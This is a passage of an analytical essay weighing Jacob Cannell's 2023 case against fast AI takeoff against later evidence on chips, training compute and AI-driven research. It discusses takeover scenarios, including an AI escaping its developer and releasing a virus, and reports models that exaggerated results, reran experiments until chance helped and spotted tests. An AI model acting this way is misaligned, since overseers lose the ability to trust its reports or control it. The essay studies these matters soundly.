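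Erdil suggested testing Cannell's bound on an actual cable, and spxtr, who worked in nanoelectronics, did the calculation for 100 metres of coaxial cable. The cable turns about nine tenths of a 1-watt signal into heat. Its theoretical capacity at that power is about 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10. Reaching that capacity would require elaborate equipment at both ends, but a single possible exception is enough to refute a claim about what physics allows.

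In his reply to Byrnes, Cannell regretted having called his limit "fundamental". He now described it as a trade-off in which designers can cut the energy per bit by making the wire bigger or the signal slower. He still thought it significant that nerve fibres and copper wires use similar amounts of energy per nanometre, although evolution and engineers had reached that result separately and with very different materials. Another commenter reread the papers by Cavin and Zhirnov from which Cannell had taken the tiles. According to this commenter, Cavin and Zhirnov used tiles to estimate the energy needed to copy a switch's output to several others in a very dense chip, and used the same formula as Byrnes for longer wires.

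If Byrnes is right, most of the 1 watt that Cannell assigned to the brain's wiring reflects the limits of known technology. Cannell's separate estimate for synapses, between 0.1 and 1 watt, does not depend on the tiles.

Cannell conceded less about cooling. A commenter rejected his radiation formula and suggested that shrinking a brain might not make it harder to cool. The commenter reasoned that halving the radius would halve the heat from the wires and quarter the surface area, but heat would pass through each unit of surface twice as fast because the layer would be half as thick. Cannell replied that a given amount of coolant can absorb only so much heat, and that shorter wires don't reduce the heat from synapses. He said he had used the radiation formula only to show how hot an uncooled machine would get. He agreed that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of active cooling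 and offered to add a correction if further checking justified one.

The contest changed the mind of its organiser, Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view. He now thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still considered many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible and important.

### Why not use more chips?

Oliver Habryka made a simpler objection in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, arguing that even if Cannell was right about the brain, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Humanity spends only a tiny part of its energy running human brains, and an AI could use far more. Habryka thought the output of a single power plant would probably be enough for an AI to disempower humanity.

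Cannell took the power plant literally. A typical one produces about a gigawatt, which could run roughly a million GPUs. A data centre that size would be 50 to 100 times as large as Frontier, the largest official supercomputer, and he guessed that the machine that trained GPT-4 was about the size of Frontier. He expected such a data centre to produce something like a hypothetical GPT-5. He thought it was impossible to build for the time being, because he estimated that Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year for businesses. Even if someone built it, he did not think 100,000 copies of the resulting model could disempower humanity.

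Cannell added that hardware as efficient as the brain would eventually let the same power plant run 100 million human-level minds. Habryka focused on this because it seemed to concede the point. Cannell said it would take enormous progress in hardware, and Habryka answered that this progress would probably come within a few decades. Cannell then agreed that energy was not an especially tight constraint on early AGI, only on a superintelligence.

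The energy needed for an AI takeover depends on the number of minds required. Cannell had defined a superintelligence as something with more intelligence than all of humanity, and used 10 billion brains as his example. A commenter thought this was too high by a factor of at least 100,000, because people coordinate so badly, which would leave at most 100,000 brains. At Cannell's rate of 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts per brain, 100,000 brains would need a million GPUs and a gigawatt, the same as the data centre he had called insufficient. No one can determine from the physics of the brain whether 100,000 human-level AIs could take over the world.

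Byrnes argued similarly in the comments on the prize announcement that an AI that needed a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. He also thought that a few thousand brains' worth of chips a year might be enough for a takeover, since the conquistadors had managed with very few people. Cannell largely agreed about the cost. He calculated that all the world's power could run about 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each, and said GPUs would run short long before energy did.

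Habryka also asked what the efficiency of hardware had to do with foom on existing chips. An AI that rewrites its own code does not change the physics of the machine it runs on. Cannell replied that the efficiency argument applied mostly to nanotechnology. He would find Yudkowsky's scenario more plausible if molecular machines could make computers a million times more efficient than the brain. This is a much narrower role for the argument than his essay had suggested. The physics can rule out one way for an AI to extend its lead, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how far better software could take the AI.

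### One open route is enough

A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post argued that an AI could take off through better software or better hardware, and that either would be enough for doom, so an argument against doom has to rule out every route. The commenter considered Cannell's case on software far weaker than his case on hardware. Cannell had at least tried to show that nothing could greatly outperform the brain's hardware by certain measures, but on software he had shown that the brain recognizes objects in very few steps and then turned to the success of current AI systems.

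Cannell admitted that his software argument was "softer and less quantitative". He relied on having predicted the success of large neural networks, and on an argument from evolution. If evolution had made the brain's hardware efficient, he argued, it had probably done the same for the way the brain learns, since both had evolved for the same length of time. This is a reason to doubt that a vastly better learning method is easy to find, but evolution was limited to methods that suited slow neurons and a small energy budget. One of Cannell's employees agreed with him about the brain's energy use but still thought rapid self-improvement through software was possible.

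After a long exchange, another reader summarized the scenario Cannell was trying to rule out. An AI in training finds a way to run itself on a tiny fraction of its computer, perhaps the equivalent of a 1998 PC. It then uses the rest of the computer to increase its intelligence and becomes a million times more capable overnight. Cannell largely accepted the summary. The reader concluded that anyone who predicts a sudden gain of more than a hundredfold on the same hardware now has to answer Cannell's objections. That conclusion fairly describes what Cannell achieved, although many people who worry about AI expect a slower takeoff.

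### Humans and chimpanzees

Several readers thought that Cannell's argument proved too much. If animal brains are efficient and intelligence grows smoothly with size and training, the same reasoning would seem to rule out humans far surpassing chimpanzees, yet humans did so with brains only about three times as large. One commenter asked how the case of AI was different.

Cannell again pointed to language, this time in terms of training data. A chimpanzee gets training data only from its own lifetime, while the amount available to a person grows with the population. A commenter then asked why brains larger than ours should not unlock something equally new, if a larger brain had helped to unlock language. Cannell expected larger brains to gain new skills and knowledge, but expected no comparable change in how learning accumulates. He had called the transition a one-time event in his posts,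 but here he allowed that there might be others and denied only that bigger brains would automatically cause them. He thought the largest effect of digital minds would probably come from their speed.

One objection was that an AI could copy its whole mind. Cannell replied that the most energy-efficient hardware would be analog, and that knowledge is hard to extract from an analog device. A commenter doubted that this would be an obstacle for long, and guessed that a few hundred researchers could solve the problem in a few years. Cannell's reply also does not apply to an AI that runs on GPUs, which are digital and which he expected to host the first AGIs.

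### A faster takeoff that is not foom

Some commenters on Cannell's second April post did not expect foom within days but still expected rapid progress. One thought AI would begin to improve itself within a few years, with humans and AI systems working together at first. Each of the early generations would take a few months and be less than twice as good as the last. Software alone might provide a gain of one to three orders of magnitude before further progress required new chips. The commenter worried most about a gain of about a hundredfold over 6 to 12 months.

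These figures fit together only if progress speeds up. Four generations in a year, each twice as good as the last, give a 16-fold improvement, so later generations would have to come faster or bring larger gains. The total is close to the "few orders of magnitude" that Cannell allowed for software, and he and the commenter differed mainly over how soon it would come. Another commenter recommended that Cannell respond to the researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff instead of to Yudkowsky. On that commenter's reading of the model, AI might go from automating 20% of work to automating all of it in a few years.

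## May 2023 to December 2026: how the predictions have fared

No AI jumped from human level to beyond all of civilization between April 2023 and December 2026, so Cannell's main prediction has held so far. But companies bought far more chips than he thought possible, and software improved so quickly that it has already made most of the gains he allowed for. AI systems have also begun to speed up AI research, although people still direct it.

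### The weekly limit with more chips

Cannell's limit of 6 × 10^26 operations a week assumed a million high-end GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in its *AI Chip Sales* data that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that does about 10^15 operations a second, the speed Cannell had assumed, so the new figure fits straight into his formula:

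1.5 × 10^7 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP/s × 6 × 10^5 s = 9 × 10^27 FLOP

This is 15 times the old limit. Cannell assumed that each level above human requires ten times the compute of the one before, so having 15 times as many chips adds only one more level a week.

| Compute to train a human-level system | Full levels gained in a week, 2023 stock | Full levels gained in a week, end-2025 stock |
|---|---|---|
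| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 1 |

If the stock tripled again during 2026, each row would gain one more level. These figures assume that an AI controls every chip in the world and can train across all of them at once, which Cannell doubted. Dividing by his penalty of 10 to 100 for scattered chips lowers the end-2025 limit to between 9 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^26, roughly the unpenalized limit in 2023.

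His forecast of chip supply was much less accurate. He had called a gigawatt data centre impossible for the time being. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected several American data centres to reach a gigawatt during 2026. If they kept to that schedule, they reached it about three years after his forecast.

### The bet that nobody made

In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Habryka offered a $1,000 bet at even odds on how fast computation per dollar would grow. He first predicted that it would double every two to three years. He then removed the upper limit on speed so that a fast AI takeoff could not make him lose. His revised proposed bet was that it would double at least once every three years for six years. Cannell said he might accept once they had agreed on what counted as an operation, which GPUs qualified and how to calculate prices, preferably from rental rates that included power.

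A reader later asked whether the bet had gone ahead. Cannell replied that the H100 offered almost no more computation per dollar than the A100 it replaced, because its price had risen in proportion to its speed. He thought he probably should have taken the bet if it covered only the flagship GPUs that most teams used for training.

The bet would have run until April 2029, and Habryka needed a fourfold improvement, or about 26% a year. Epoch AI found in 2024 that AI chips' performance per dollar had been improving by around 30% a year, or a factor of 4.8 over six years. Habryka would win narrowly if that trend continued. But Cannell preferred terms based on rental prices, which could change the result because rents rise when chips are scarce. Newer chips also gain much of their speed from less precise arithmetic, which helps Habryka only if those operations count. A win for Habryka would be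 weak evidence about transistor density, which was Cannell's real subject.

### Training compute and software

Cannell expected AGI to take roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, and put the plausible range at 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

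backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 for one of them. Even then, the best systems would be only slightly above Cannell's range.

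It is unclear whether these models are AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. So Cannell's prediction is on track but not yet confirmed.

The compute figures also leave out the research behind each model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, since companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. Cannell's weekly formula also omits this research and counts only the final training run. An AI that had to run thousands of experiments to find its next design would improve more slowly than the table suggests.

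Software is where Cannell's case has come under most strain. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Sustained from April 2023 to December 2026, that rate gives

6^3.6 ≈ 600

or nearly three orders of magnitude. Cannell had allowed for "perhaps a few". The total is still within his allowance, but the field has gone through most of it in under four years, and the systems that benefited are still neural networks, as he predicted.

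However, the gains came gradually, and foom requires them all at once. At sixfold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 67 weeks, so an AI would have to speed up software progress by a factor of 67 to make one every week.

Some of the measured progress may also depend on hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explained that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one method saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. An AI confined to a fixed stock of chips would miss the gains from scaling up. Davidson thought the effect was probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and their scale doesn't change much in that time.

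Reinforcement learning has complicated Cannell's view that large training runs on text would determine the pace of AI progress. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored only 137. The commenter who told Cannell in 2023 that developers would improve models mostly by adjusting existing ones was partly right, although reinforcement learning can also take a great deal of compute.

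### AI systems as AI researchers

Recursive self-improvement requires an AI that can find better training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability by Epoch AI. The group gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a technique for the later stage of training. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent technique invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

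OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous count, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance, although its write-up reported a gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still did not match its result, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

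This is one task with one human comparison, and Owen and Bye thought that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and criticizes most other tests for covering only narrow problems with easily checked answers.

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably caused most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck or strong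 diminishing returns that would stop it from growing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. If Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later, the speed-up was a one-time gain that would not necessarily lead to another. The public data fit both explanations.

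Even on METR's reading, progress is much slower than foom. If software efficiency also improved at twice its earlier rate, a tenfold gain would take about eight months. The yearly gain would be 36-fold, not far short of the hundredfold gain in 6 to 12 months that worried one of Cannell's commenters in 2023. So far, this middle position describes events better than Yudkowsky's foom or the slower progress Cannell predicted.

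### Smooth progress, but faster than expected

METR also measures how long a task an AI can complete, by timing human experts on a set of tasks and finding the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted in January 2026, when the record was about five hours, that the best model would reach 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours and that her forecast already looked much too conservative. The estimate for the new model was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

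METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that these abilities were becoming more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continuing exponential growth in some abilities, after an earlier trend in which task length doubled every four months. The models' judgment lagged behind. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

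Other measures also show gradual progress that has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. No company has pulled far ahead of the others, and such a lead was among Cannell's conditions for foom. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on Anthropic's version of the index and OpenAI's scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable settings. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3.

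All this fits Cannell's forecast of smooth but accelerating progress, though his dates look less secure. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Cannell had said that things would get strange only in the late 2020s, so even Todd's estimate would fall at the early end of Cannell's range. The 2047 or so date is harder to reconcile with Todd's estimate. But that date comes from a model of economic output, and benchmark scores can't refute it, because AI could automate research long before it transforms the rest of the economy.

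### Nanotechnology, the 2025 book and human-like minds

Nobody has built a molecular machine of the kind Drexler imagined. Cannell's prediction was about the limits of what even a superintelligence could build, so the absence of such machines hardly tests it.

Yudkowsky's case has come to depend less on them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gains influence through people and companies, releases an engineered virus, and only later becomes vastly more intelligent. This is close to the danger Cannell set aside in 2023, and his arguments about nanotechnology and a week of training do not rebut it.

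On the brain, the book argues from speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times, so even if it took a thousand transistor operations to replace one nerve signal, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Cannell's figures suggest what this would cost. He allowed 10 kilowatts of GPUs for one brain's worth of thought, and if power rises in proportion to speed, one mind at 10,000 times human speed needs 100 megawatts. That is a tenth of a gigawatt data centre, expensive but well within reach. (It also assumes that engineers can move data around the chips fast enough, which Cannell considered the harder problem.)

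The evidence on whether AI minds resemble human ones is mixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from human text but had developed a different method of adding during training. This supports the commenter who told Cannell in 2023 that imitating human writing does not require thinking as people do.

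Reinforcement learning weakens Cannell's argument further, because a model that learns from rewards no longer learns only from human examples. Kaplan warned that flawed reward systems can teach models to chase scores, and Epoch AI may have seen this when its two models kept rerunning their experiments. Researchers under pressure also rerun experiments, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether it came from human text or from the rewards.

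One result is more favourable to Cannell. 机器之心 reports that the scores of four recent Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan suggested that models with a stronger grounding in text learn more from alignment training. He called the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested.

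### How much a year without foom proves

Cannell wrote that every year without foom is evidence against it. This is correct, but how strong the evidence is depends on how likely foom was to have happened already. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone in 2023 gave even odds to two theories. On one, foom will happen eventually, with a 30% chance that it would have come by now. On the other, it never will. The probability of the foom theory after no foom is

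(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

so it falls only from 50% to 41%. If foom can start only when an AI matches the best human researchers, the chance that it would have come by now was smaller still. At 5%, the foom theory drops to just under 49%. Since Epoch AI's tests suggest that no model had reached that level by late 2026, the quiet years tell us little. A few years without foom after AI can do a whole company's research would tell us far more.

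Nothing has yet tested Cannell's claim that each year also makes a takeover harder. He said four developments would make foom more likely, and one of them, a low compute requirement for matching the brain, remains possible. The supply of GPUs has grown enormously, although most are not for rent.

| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No foom within days | None has happened, and METR found about a twofold speed-up at Anthropic | Right so far, but a weak test |
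| Smooth but accelerating progress, with a median date of about 2047 | Epoch AI and METR measured gradual progress that sped up | Right about the pattern; the date looks late |
| AGI at roughly GPT-4's training compute, superintelligence at far more | Most 2026 Claude models used under 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan, but none that Hong tested met an employee's standard | On course for AGI; untested for superintelligence |
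| A few orders of magnitude from software, no sudden leap, neural networks still best | About 600-fold at Ho and colleagues' rate, gained gradually and with neural networks | Right about the leap and the networks; too little room for further gains |
| Slow growth in GPU supply and an approaching end to Moore's law | At least 15 times Cannell's estimate of the stock by the end of 2025 | Wrong about supply; open on transistor density |
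| No strong nanotechnology | No such machines, but no superintelligence to design them | Untested |
| Human-like AI minds | Human-sounding explanations, but some unfamiliar methods underneath | Partly right |
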